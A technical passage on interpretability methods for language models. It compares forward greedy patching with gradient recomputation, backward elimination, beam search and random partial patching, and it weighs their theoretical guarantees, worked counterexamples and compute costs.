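Patches 1 and 2 raise the metric by 5 together, but neither does anything alone. The gradient scores for patches 1, 2 and 3 at the base run are 0, 0 and 1, so the loop applies patch 3 first. After recomputation, the slope for patch 1 is $5t_2$, which is still 0 because patch 2 has not been applied, and the slope for patch 2 is 0 for the same reason. Whichever patch the loop applies second, the two chosen patches raise the metric by only 1, a fifth of what the best pair achieves.

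Exact greedy search does no better, because the isolated effects are also 0, 0 and 1. Both methods look only one patch ahead, so a more accurate estimate of the next patch's effect can't help. Their result can also be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one. If the first term were $0.01t_3$, both would still choose patch 3 and reach 0.01 instead of 5.

The curvature at the base run includes the pair's interaction, $H_{12} = 5$. But a recomputed score includes a patch's pair terms only with patches already made, so the loop would have to make patch 1 or 2 before the other's score reflected their interaction.

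Such pairs are likely when patches remove information that the prompt states twice, or a head and its backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that greedy ranking by isolated effects misses mechanisms that only a search over combinations can find.

### Large effects behind a flat gradient

The loop can also miss a patch that would be valuable on its own. Consider

$$F = 4t_1^2 + t_2 + t_3,$$

again with two patches allowed. Patch 1 has an isolated effect of 4, but its slope at the base run is 0, as can happen when attention is saturated. The loop makes patches 2 and 3, for a joint effect of 2. Patch 1 with either of the others would give 5. Recomputing doesn't help because no other patch changes the slope for patch 1. Exact greedy search does find patch 1, in the first round.

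The loop also can't detect this error, because it measures the metric only after the patches it applies, not for the candidates it passes over. Measuring the few highest-scoring candidates at each step wouldn't reliably help either, because patch 1 has the lowest score.

### Order and ties

The first patch the loop makes may not belong in the best set. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 each supply a different fact worth 3, while token 3 supplies two thirds of both:

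$$F = 3t_1 + 3t_2 + 4t_3 - 2t_1t_3 - 2t_2t_3.$$

The loop first patches token 3, which scores 4. Tokens 1 and 2 then score 1 each, so patching either one brings the total to 5. The best pair is tokens 1 and 2, which reach 6 without token 3, the loop's first choice. Adding token 3 to that pair changes nothing.

When two tokens are exact duplicates, the choice between them depends on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the earlier position. After recomputation, the other copy scores zero only because it adds nothing to the tokens already picked, so a token's absence from the final set doesn't show that it is unimportant.

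Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that ties can greatly affect which pixels are selected. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced an image classifier's confidence, until 5 percent of the pixels remained. For one network, these pixels were concentrated along the bottom border. They suspected that the tie-breaking rule caused this, so they added random noise with a variance of $10^{-12}$ to the outputs. The selected pixels then moved towards the centre of the images.

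Searching again without the tokens already selected can find the alternatives. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) find a small set of words that is enough for a classifier's decision, mask it, and repeat until the remaining words no longer support the decision. In one beer review, they found three separate sets, each sufficient for a positive prediction about the beer's aroma. The sets cannot overlap, so the procedure misses alternatives that share a word with an earlier set.

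### Inputs unlike the training data

A search over sets also tests the model on unusual inputs, such as a mixture of two prompts or a text full of gaps.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on its random starting weights and other chance factors in training, not on what it learned from the data. To test this, they trained a second set of BERT text classifiers on both complete and heavily masked texts, then searched for small sets of tokens that preserved each classifier's confidence when everything else was masked.

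On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, random search found sets of tokens that gave ordinary classifiers an average of 1.5 percentage points more confidence than the full text did. For classifiers trained on masked text, the best sets it found gave 15.4 points less confidence than the full text. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push confidence to an extreme. A search that maximises a joint effect may therefore pick sets because they are unfamiliar to the model. On the other datasets, though, the difference between the two kinds of classifier was small.

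The choice of replacement also matters. When some randomly chosen tokens were replaced, BERT's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews was up to 10 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token.

Image experiments by Carter and colleagues show that the selected sets can be specific to one model. One network classified its own 5 percent subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second network with the same design reached only 25.8 percent on them. People shown similar subsets were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

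But new networks trained on such pixel subsets classified the corresponding test subsets almost as well as ordinary networks classify full images. The researchers take this as evidence that the pixels carry real statistical patterns. Another possible explanation is that the positions of the selected pixels reveal the first network's prediction, because the selection procedure used that prediction on the test images too.

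### The greedy guarantee

Exact greedy search with $k$ patches achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the effect of the best set of $k$ if the joint effect of a set, $f(S) = F(v_S) - F(0)$, meets two conditions. Adding a patch must never lower $f$, and a patch must add at least as much to a set as to any larger set that contains it. The second condition is called diminishing returns, or submodularity.

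The proof compares the current set $S$ with the best set $S^*$:

$$f(S^*) - f(S) \le f(S \cup S^*) - f(S) \le \sum_{i \in S^* \setminus S} \left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right] \le k \times \text{(largest available gain)}.$$

The first inequality holds because adding patches never lowers $f$, and the second holds because of diminishing returns. Each greedy step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the gap is left, which is always below $1/e$. With two patches, greedy search is guaranteed at least 75 percent of the best possible gain. The example with overlapping facts meets both conditions, and greedy search reaches 5 out of 6 there, or 83 percent.

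The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to gradient scores. If the loop's choice always gains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest available gain, the guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\alpha}$ by the same argument. In the example with $4t_1^2$, the loop gains 1 when 4 is available, so $\alpha$ is a quarter and the guarantee drops to 22 percent. If a flat gradient leads the loop to a patch that gains nothing, $\alpha$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

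Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, study what remains when diminishing returns hold only approximately. They use the submodularity ratio

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,T} \frac{\sum_{i \in T} \left[f(L \cup \{i\}) - f(L)\right]}{f(L \cup T) - f(L)},$$

which compares what the patches in $T$ add separately with what they add together. Here $L$ is any part of the set that greedy search selects, and $T$ is any group of up to $k$ other patches. The guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\gamma}$, so a ratio of one half still ensures 39 percent.

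*EXACT* (2026), which uses the bound to choose attributes for personalising a model's output, says the ratio measures departure from additivity and falls as interactions grow stronger. That description fits only complementary interactions. When patches are redundant, their separate gains add up to more than their joint gain, so even strong redundancy does not weaken the guarantee.

In the pair example, patches 1 and 2 add 0 separately and 5 together, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the guarantee disappears. Finding $\gamma$ exactly requires testing a huge number of sets, but any one group of patches gives an upper limit. In the earlier attention example, masking either of two tokens changed the head's output by 0.0033 and masking both changed it by 0.9966, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.0067 and the guarantee is less than 1 percent.

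Complementary patches, such as those to a head and its backup, violate the condition of diminishing returns (submodularity), which Carter and colleagues consider an inappropriate assumption for learned functions in general. Other patches violate the condition that adding a patch never reduces the total effect. For example, patching every head in GPT-2 small did less damage than patching the circuit alone. A patch's effect can also change sign during the search. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching one negative name mover normally raises the logit difference, but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are patched.

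The theory still helps compare methods. For a one-shot ranking by measured isolated effects, the corresponding guarantee is only $\gamma/k$. Suppose a prompt contains 20 redundant copies of one token, each with an isolated effect of 6, and 20 other tokens with independent effects of 5.9 each. With 20 patches, the one-shot ranking selects all the copies, for a total effect of 6. Greedy search selects one copy and 19 of the other tokens, for a total effect of 118.1.

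Elenberg and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a method that recomputes the gradient after each choice. The method chooses features for a regression and refits all their coefficients at every step, and the proof requires a concave objective. The guarantee doesn't apply to patching, because patching doesn't refit anything and a language model's metric may not be concave.

### Starting with everything patched

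Backward elimination starts with every patch in place and repeatedly undoes the one whose removal should reduce the combined effect least, recomputing the gradient each time. In the pair example, the gradients with all three patches in place are 5, 5 and 1, so the method undoes patch 3 and leaves patches 1 and 2, the best pair. It also solves the example with overlapping facts, where the gradients with all patches in place are 1, 1 and 0.

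Carter and colleagues argue in their 2018 paper that backward selection copes better with interactions because it always tests the remaining features together. Their version measures the effect of each removal exactly and continues until no features are left, since confidence can fall below the required level and later recover. It then restores features in reverse order until confidence reaches that level. Removing any single feature from the resulting set would drop confidence below it again.

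Backward elimination can fail where the forward loop succeeds. If the budget in the pair example is one patch, backward elimination undoes patch 3 first and then has to undo one patch of the pair, which leaves an effect of 0. The forward loop picks patch 3 and gets an effect of 1, the best possible.

Removing several patches per gradient is also risky. In the five-token example, all three copies have a gradient of zero when everything is patched. If the method removes patches one at a time, the last copy's score rises to 6 once the other two are gone, and the method ends with the best pair. If it removes three at once, it removes every copy and ends with an effect of 4.9 instead of 8.5. Carter and colleagues removed 100 pixels per gradient on large photographs, because exact elimination would have required about 4 billion forward passes per image. The sets they found were always sufficient,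 but could be larger than those from exact elimination.

The starting point also matters. With two matched prompts, the fully patched text is the source prompt, which is ordinary text, but with fillers it is all filler, so the first gradients describe the model's behaviour on a very strange input.

The loop can also combine the two directions by patching beyond the budget and then undoing the excess patches. In the pair example, it makes patch 3, then one of the tied patches, say patch 1. Patch 2 now scores 5, and after the loop makes it, undoing patch 3 loses the least. In a long prompt, though, the loop may make many patches with small positive scores before it reaches either member of the pair.

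### Keeping several sets

A beam search keeps the $b$ best partial sets at each step instead of one. With $b = 2$, the search keeps patch 3 and one of the tied patches in the first round of the pair example. If it keeps patch 1, the next gradient gives patch 2 a score of 5, and the search finds the pair.

This works only because so few tokens compete for places in the beam. If we add ten tokens worth 0.1 each, eleven candidates score above zero in the first round, and the beam needs a width of 12 to keep even one member of the pair. Real prompts can have hundreds of tokens with small positive scores.

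Hase and colleagues compared a gradient-guided beam search with simpler methods, allowing each about 1,000 forward and backward passes per text. The beam search started from random sets of tokens, used the gradient to decide which token to swap in and which to swap out, and kept three sets. They tested it on five datasets with two measures and two kinds of training. Trying random sets gave a better average result than the beam search in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

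The best method overall ran ten local searches from random starting sets and accepted a change only if the measured result improved. It had a better average than random search in all 20 comparisons. The comparisons used BERT classifiers and measured a probability, which can saturate and flatten the gradient, so they don't show that gradient-guided search would lose to random search if the metric were a logit difference. The results still suggest spending some of the computation on measuring complete sets.

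### Patching groups together

Researchers who suspect that two tokens work together can treat them as one candidate. The pieces of a name or the words of a sentence are natural groups. But a group's gradient score is the sum of its members' scores, which is still 0 for patches 1 and 2. Grouping them turns their interaction into the single-patch error of the combined patch. If both move by a fraction $t$, the metric changes by $5t^2$, which has a slope of 0 at the start. Researchers can detect the group's effect only by measuring it with a forward pass or by taking the gradient at $t = 1/2$, where the slope is 5.

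Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backup heads by testing groups of heads, which they chose using hypotheses about what the heads did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say this approach does not scale and is no longer standard practice, and suggest automating the discovery of components with similar functions. Poorly chosen groups can also waste the budget on members that contribute nothing, or separate two tokens that matter only together.

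### Averaging over random partial patches

Another option is to score each candidate while random subsets of the others are in place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, do this for edges with uniform gradient sampling. The method ablates one edge by a random fraction, ablates a random subset of the others, and takes the gradient with respect to that fraction. The average gradient over all fractions equals the effect of fully ablating the edge, so with enough samples the score approaches the edge's average measured effect across the random subsets. The method uses these averages to adjust how often it includes each edge.

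If each patch is present half the time, the average scores in the pair example are 2.5, 2.5 and 1, so the pair ranks first. In the five-token example, each copy of the decisive token contributes only when the other two are absent, which happens a quarter of the time, so each copy scores 1.5 and ranks below the two minor tokens. A fixed ranking by these averages therefore makes the same mistake as integrated gradients along the joint path. The table compares this ranking with the two loops, which remove or add one patch at a time.

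| Example and budget | Forward loop | Backward elimination | Random partial patches | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary pair, one patch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complementary pair, two patches | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Five tokens, two patches | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

Adjusting the probabilities could reduce the problem with copies, since a copy that is usually present lowers the average effect of the others. But Li and Janson note that the losses of different subsets may be unrelated, so the approach relies on the model being reasonably well behaved. In the circuit benchmark *MIB* (2025), uniform gradient sampling was competitive with EAP-IG at finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour. It did less well on a measure that favours components with a positive effect, and EAP-IG had the best average on both measures.

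### Checking that nothing can be dropped

Researchers can test whether a set contains unnecessary members, whatever method selected it. *Explaining the Explainer* removes the components of a circuit one at a time and counts the circuit as minimal if each removal leaves performance at least a set amount below the full model's. The test is informative only if the circuit starts out performing close to the full model, because otherwise even a useless component could pass. If two components duplicate each other, both fail, but removing both would destroy the circuit, so researchers must remove one and test again.

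*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) does this for text with a system called BLIP. It looks for a small set of sentences that gets the same answer from a language model as the whole document does. After a quick first selection, BLIP deletes sentences whose removal leaves the answer unchanged, and repeats the pass until it can delete no more. On five question-answering datasets, the final sets averaged about 3 to 11 percent of the text and always reproduced the answer. The sentences GPT-4o selected when asked for the relevant ones reproduced it only 65 to 79 percent of the time.

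Even a set that passes can be larger than necessary. Lin and colleagues describe a document of four sentences in which only three sets reproduce the answer: sentence 1 alone, sentences 1 to 3, and the whole document. BLIP deletes sentence 4, then stops because deleting any one of the other three changes the answer. It does not test deleting sentences 2 and 3 together. Lin and colleagues call a set minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller part of the set reproduces the answer.

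They state that the two are equivalent if every sufficient set can grow to the full document one sentence at a time without losing the answer. They found such a path for 97 to 99 percent of questions, depending on the model. But this condition doesn't guarantee equivalence. Suppose sentences 1 and 4 are also sufficient together, as are 1, 2 and 4. Sentence 1 now has a path to the full document, but BLIP still deletes sentence 4 first and then can't get below three sentences.

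Requiring that adding sentences to a sufficient set never change the answer is a stronger condition that does rule this out. In tests with randomly enlarged sets, the answer stayed the same 88 to 94 percent of the time. Even when the condition holds, a different set elsewhere in the document could be smaller. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly distinguishes quasi-minimal circuits from those with the fewest possible components.

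A minimality check also can't show that a better set exists. In the pair example, patch 3 passes because removing it lowers the metric from 1 to 0, although patches 1 and 2 together would give 5. The check also doesn't show that the selected text explains the answer. A model asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 should answer 3, and the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce that answer.

For this reason, BLIP can return several minimal sets for a person to compare. In one example, the question was when a scientific paper was published. Two of the sets contained real evidence for the year, while a third came from the reference list and contained the date of a different paper.

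## What each method costs and how often to recompute

Recomputing the gradient after each patch takes more computation than ranking once, but far less than measuring every remaining candidate at each step. The difference depends on the number of candidates $n$, the number of patches $k$ and the computation needed for one pass through the model.

### Counting the passes

One-shot ranking takes three passes: forward on the source prompt, forward on the base prompt, and backward from the metric. Recomputation repeats the last two for every patch. Exact greedy search needs no backward passes, but it tries $n$ candidates for the first patch, $n-1$ for the second, and so on, for a total of

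$$n + (n-1) + \dots + (n-k+1) = kn - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

Backward elimination starts with all $n$ patches in place and undoes $n-k$ of them. In the table, $\lceil k/b \rceil$ means $k/b$ rounded up.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | $2$ | $1$ |
| One-shot ranking, then exact checks of the top $m$ | $m+2$ | $1$ |
| Recomputation after every patch | $k+1$ | $k$ |
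| Recomputation after every $b$ patches | $\lceil k/b \rceil + 1$ | $\lceil k/b \rceil$ |
| Exact greedy search | $kn - k(k-1)/2$ | $0$ |
| Backward elimination with gradients | $n-k+1$ | $n-k$ |
| Exact backward elimination | $[n(n+1) - k(k+1)]/2$ | $0$ |

The rows for exact searches leave out the source and base runs, which hardly change the totals. The gradient methods need one more forward pass to measure the joint effect of the finished set.

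### 1,000 tokens and 20 patches

This example uses a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and a budget of 20 patches. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication, and a teraFLOP is a trillion of them. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, gives the arithmetic for a linear layer. For each token, the forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass takes two more per parameter to compute the gradient at the layer's input and another two to compute the gradient for the weights.

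Attribution doesn't need gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. *DATE-LM* (2025) makes the same approximation for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Each forward or backward pass takes about $2 \times 8\text{ billion} \times 1{,}000$ FLOP, or 16 teraFLOP. This estimate leaves out the compute for comparing positions in attention and any savings from caching.

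| Method | Passes | TeraFLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | 3 | 48 |
| One-shot ranking, then exact checks of the top 100 | 103 | 1,648 |
| Recomputation after every patch | 41 | 656 |
| Recomputation after every five patches | 9 | 144 |
| Exact greedy search | 19,810 | about 317,000 |
| Backward elimination with gradients | 1,961 | about 31,400 |
| Exact backward elimination | 500,290 | about 8 million |

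Recomputing after every patch takes about 14 times as much computation as one-shot ranking, but exact greedy search takes about 480 times as much as recomputing. Exact search needs nearly $n$ passes per patch and recomputation needs two, so the second ratio is generally close to $n/2$ and grows with the length of the prompt.

For 656 teraFLOP, one could instead rank once and check the top 38 candidates exactly. That would correct single-patch errors but not interactions.

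The number of checks needed varies greatly between tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked neurons in Gemma-2-9B in order of their gradient scores until the average error across all estimates fell to 1 percent. This took 32 checks per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for the name task and 5,664 for factual completion. Finding the few largest effects usually takes far fewer checks, because most of the remaining error is in the estimates for neurons with small effects.

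### Attention and memory

The compute needed to compare positions in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) calculates that the backward pass through this step also takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because both matrices being multiplied are activations that need gradients.

This matters little at 1,000 tokens. In a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which is typical for 8 billion parameters, attention at that length adds about 0.5 teraFLOP to a forward pass and 1 to a backward pass. At 100,000 tokens, it adds about 5,200 teraFLOP to a forward pass that otherwise takes 1,600. The backward pass then takes almost 1.8 times as much compute as the forward pass, so the simple count understates how much compute recomputation takes relative to exact patching.

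Memory can limit gradient methods too. A run without a backward pass can discard each layer's activations once later layers no longer need them, but a backward pass needs the activations from every layer. If they don't fit in memory, one can store some and recalculate the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass. Doing this in all 20 rounds would raise the compute needed to recompute the attributions from 656 to 976 teraFLOP. The Hessian-vector correction uses even more memory because, as Zhang and Wang explain, it also requires a record of how the gradient was computed.

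### Passes that have to wait

Each round of recomputation depends on the patch made in the round before, so its 20 rounds must run one after another. Exact greedy search also has 20 rounds, but the thousand or so forward passes within a round are independent. With enough hardware to run them all at once, exact search could finish sooner than recomputation because its rounds have no backward pass. With less hardware, the patched runs must be processed in groups, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) points out. If 16 runs fit in memory together, the first round takes 63 groups.

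Even modest grouping makes exact patches much faster than the FLOP count suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' timings for Gemma-2-9B, one gradient ranking involved only three passes but took the same time as 33 to 75 exact measurements, depending on the task.

At those rates, exact greedy search in the worked case would take 13 to 30 times as long as recomputation, instead of 480 times. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because Zhang and colleagues' tasks use short prompts, which leave much of a processor idle unless many run together. A single pass over 1,000 tokens already uses more of the processor, so running passes together would save less time.

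Hessian-vector products are also slow compared with batched exact patches. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues ran the products one at a time, and each took as long as about 15 exact patches run in batches of 16.

### AttriBoT and the reuse of unchanged text

A patch leaves the activations at earlier positions unchanged, so patched runs repeat much of the same work. Storing the keys and values for the earlier tokens allows the next run to start at the first changed token.

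*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses caching to speed up exact removal of context. The method removes each sentence or paragraph in turn and measures how much the log-probability of the model's original response falls. This takes one forward pass per piece of text, plus one for the full context. On average, half the context comes before the removed piece, so caching should halve the computation, but the measured speedup was 1.6 times.

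In the worked case, caching would cut the compute for exact greedy search by up to half, to about 160,000 teraFLOP. It would cut the compute for recomputing the attribution after each patch by at most about a quarter, and only if the saved activations stay in memory. A patch doesn't change the activations at earlier positions, but it does change their gradients, so each backward pass must still cover the whole prompt.

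Liu and colleagues' other savings are approximations:

- **Groups first.** They remove whole paragraphs, keep those with the largest effects, and then test sentences in the shortened text. With 100 paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping five paragraphs reduces the work about tenfold.
- **A smaller model.** They give a smaller model the large model's response and measure how removals change its probability. For Llama 3.1 70B, the sentence effects had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.
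- **A shortlist.** They rank sentences with the smaller model and measure only the top ones with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten contained 85 percent of the sentences with unusually large effects.

Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. On HotpotQA, agreement with the sentences human annotators had marked as important fell by only about 10 percent.

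Testing paragraphs first assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two across HotpotQA paragraphs, leaving the rest of the context intact. Kang and colleagues' finding that interactions explained most of the variance for short HotpotQA prompts seems to conflict with this, but they removed about half the sentences at random. A correlation also doesn't show that the two quantities are equal, and this one can't reveal whether a fact is repeated in different paragraphs.

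Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of model evaluations needn't grow with the number of tokens. They treat removal as a gradual change and expand its effect as a Taylor series. One gradient gives every token's first-order term exactly. To estimate the higher-order terms, they move all the tokens in a random direction and track how each token's gradient changes. They average the results over many such directions, then compute exact values for the tokens with the noisiest estimates.

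To estimate every single-token removal to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, this takes a number of evaluations proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

They also prove that no method using the same kind of evaluation can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the expression is about 215, but the formula leaves out a constant, and each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary pass because it computes derivatives of several orders.

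The result requires the model to be stable, meaning that the overall size of its higher derivatives stays bounded as the prompt grows and falls quickly as the order of the derivative increases. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, but Liaw and colleagues note that stability depends on how one makes removal gradual. The method also estimates only the effect of each token on its own, so it could replace the sweep over all tokens but not the search for a set of tokens.

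### How many patches per gradient

The best evidence on batches comes from image classifiers. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) selects features in rounds. Each round computes integrated gradients from the current state, then fixes the highest-scoring features at their real values for later rounds. A simpler version, Sequential Gradient, uses one gradient per round, which is the same as recomputing after every batch of patches.

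One experiment compared repeated ranking, using 100 rounds of 20 gradients each, with ordinary integrated gradients, using all 2,000 gradients in a single round. For each of 1,466 ImageNet pictures, it kept only the top-ranked pixel values and measured the probability of the class predicted for the full image. Averaged over the number of values kept, this probability was 0.85 for repeated ranking and 0.26 for a single ranking.

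For pixels, this comes close to a direct test of repeated ranking, since both methods used the same kind of score and the same number of gradients. Repeated ranking also kept the probabilities of all the classes closer to those for the full image, with an average divergence of 0.67 instead of 2.08. A high probability alone would be weak evidence, because small sets of pixels can make a classifier confident for odd reasons.

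Using several gradients per round may not help much when the amount of computation is fixed. Axiotis and colleagues selected features for predicting ad clicks, then trained new models on them. With 30 features, the loss was 0.4508 using one gradient per round, 0.4509 using five, and 0.4533 using a single ranking. All three methods processed the same amount of data.

The next table covers the 20 patches in the worked case. For each batch size, it shows the compute required and the number of pairs whose interactions the scores leave out because both patches are applied in the same batch.

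| Patches per gradient | Rounds | TeraFLOP | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 48 | 190 |
| 10 | 2 | 80 | 90 |
| 5 | 4 | 144 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 336 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 656 | 0 |

The first extra gradient takes 32 teraFLOP and accounts for interactions in 100 pairs of patches. Going from two patches per gradient to one requires another 320 teraFLOP and adds only the last 10 pairs. Moderate batches of patches per gradient are therefore a good default, but the last few pairs can matter most if they are near-duplicates with similar scores.

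Axiotis and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for functions with diminishing returns, a better guarantee than that of one-shot methods requires a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as $\log n/\log\log n$. This minimum grows very slowly with $n$, which suggests that a few rounds may achieve a lot. It doesn't show that a few gradients are enough, because more rounds may be needed and the result applies to algorithms that may test a great many sets in each round.

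### Comparing the predicted and measured effects

There is no need to choose the batch size in advance. The sum of the gradient scores predicts the joint effect, and one forward pass measures it, so the gap between them can show when recomputation is worthwhile:

1. Rank all the candidates once from the base run and add up the scores of the top $k$.
2. Patch the top $k$ together and measure their joint effect.
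3. If it is close to the predicted sum, check for errors that cancel, as described below, and stop if there are none.
4. If it isn't close, go back to the base run and patch only the first $b$ candidates. Compare their measured gain with the sum of their scores.
5. If these agree, keep the batch, compute a new gradient and choose the next $b$. If they disagree, undo the batch and try only its top half.
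6. Repeat until $k$ patches are in place.

In the earlier five-token example with two patches allowed, the top two tokens in the first ranking are copies of the same fact. Their scores add up to 12, but patching both has an effect of 6. Halving the batch leaves one copy, whose predicted and measured effects are both 6. After that patch, token 4 ranks highest under the recomputed gradient, and the predicted and measured totals are both 8.5.

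The comparisons add little compute, because recomputation already measures the gain after each batch. In the worked case, a failed one-shot ranking followed by four successful batches of five takes 11 passes, or 176 teraFLOP, including the final measurement. Each batch that fails adds one forward pass.

If the gap is still large when the batch contains a single patch, the cause must be a single-patch error, and recomputing gradients more often won't remove it. Computation is then better used to check the leading candidates exactly. This will probably happen often with patches to the whole residual stream at a position, since Zhang and Wang found median errors above 40 percent for them.

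The acceptable gap is a matter of judgement. A gap of 20 percent may not affect the choice of tokens if the chosen ones score far above the rest, but a gap of 5 percent could change it if dozens of candidates have nearly equal scores.

### When agreement is accidental

The predicted and measured effects can agree because two errors cancel. In the earlier example $F = t_1 + t_2 + (t_1 - t_2)^2$, single-patch errors totaling +2 cancel an interaction of −2. Measuring each chosen patch alone detects this, because the isolated effects add up to 4, while the joint effect is 2. For 20 patches, this takes 20 forward passes (320 teraFLOP), which can run in parallel.

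Interactions can also cancel each other, and then even the isolated effects give no warning. Consider

$$F = 3t_1 + 3t_2 - 3t_1t_2 + t_3 + t_4 + 3t_3t_4.$$

The gradient scores are 3, 3, 1 and 1, which are also the exact isolated effects. They add up to 8, which is also the joint effect. But patches 1 and 2 are redundant, while patches 3 and 4 are complementary. If only three patches are allowed, selecting them by score would give 1, 2 and one of the others, for an effect of 4. Patches 1, 3 and 4 would have an effect of 8.

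Patching random halves of the chosen set can detect both kinds of cancellation. In a random half of 20 patches, the single-patch errors add up to half their full total on average, and the pair interactions to about 24 percent of theirs, because both members of a pair have to be in the half. Errors that cancel in the full set therefore usually don't cancel in the halves.

If the interactions of a redundant pair and a complementary pair cancel, a random half of the patches still contains exactly one of the pairs about 39 percent of the time. The measured effect then differs from the predicted sum by the full size of that pair's interaction. Testing ten random halves takes 160 teraFLOP and misses the problem less than 1 percent of the time.

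These checks test only the chosen patches, so they can miss a better candidate outside the set if its effect is hidden by a flat gradient or by a partner that hasn't been patched. One way to look for such candidates is to patch random subsets of the rest, as Kramár and colleagues do in their test for missed effects. Interactions bias the test's estimates, but under a simple model the bias is proportional to the share of candidates patched at once. Smaller subsets therefore reduce the bias, but they require more runs because each candidate appears in fewer of them. Keeping the chosen patches in place during these runs would also reveal candidates that complement them.
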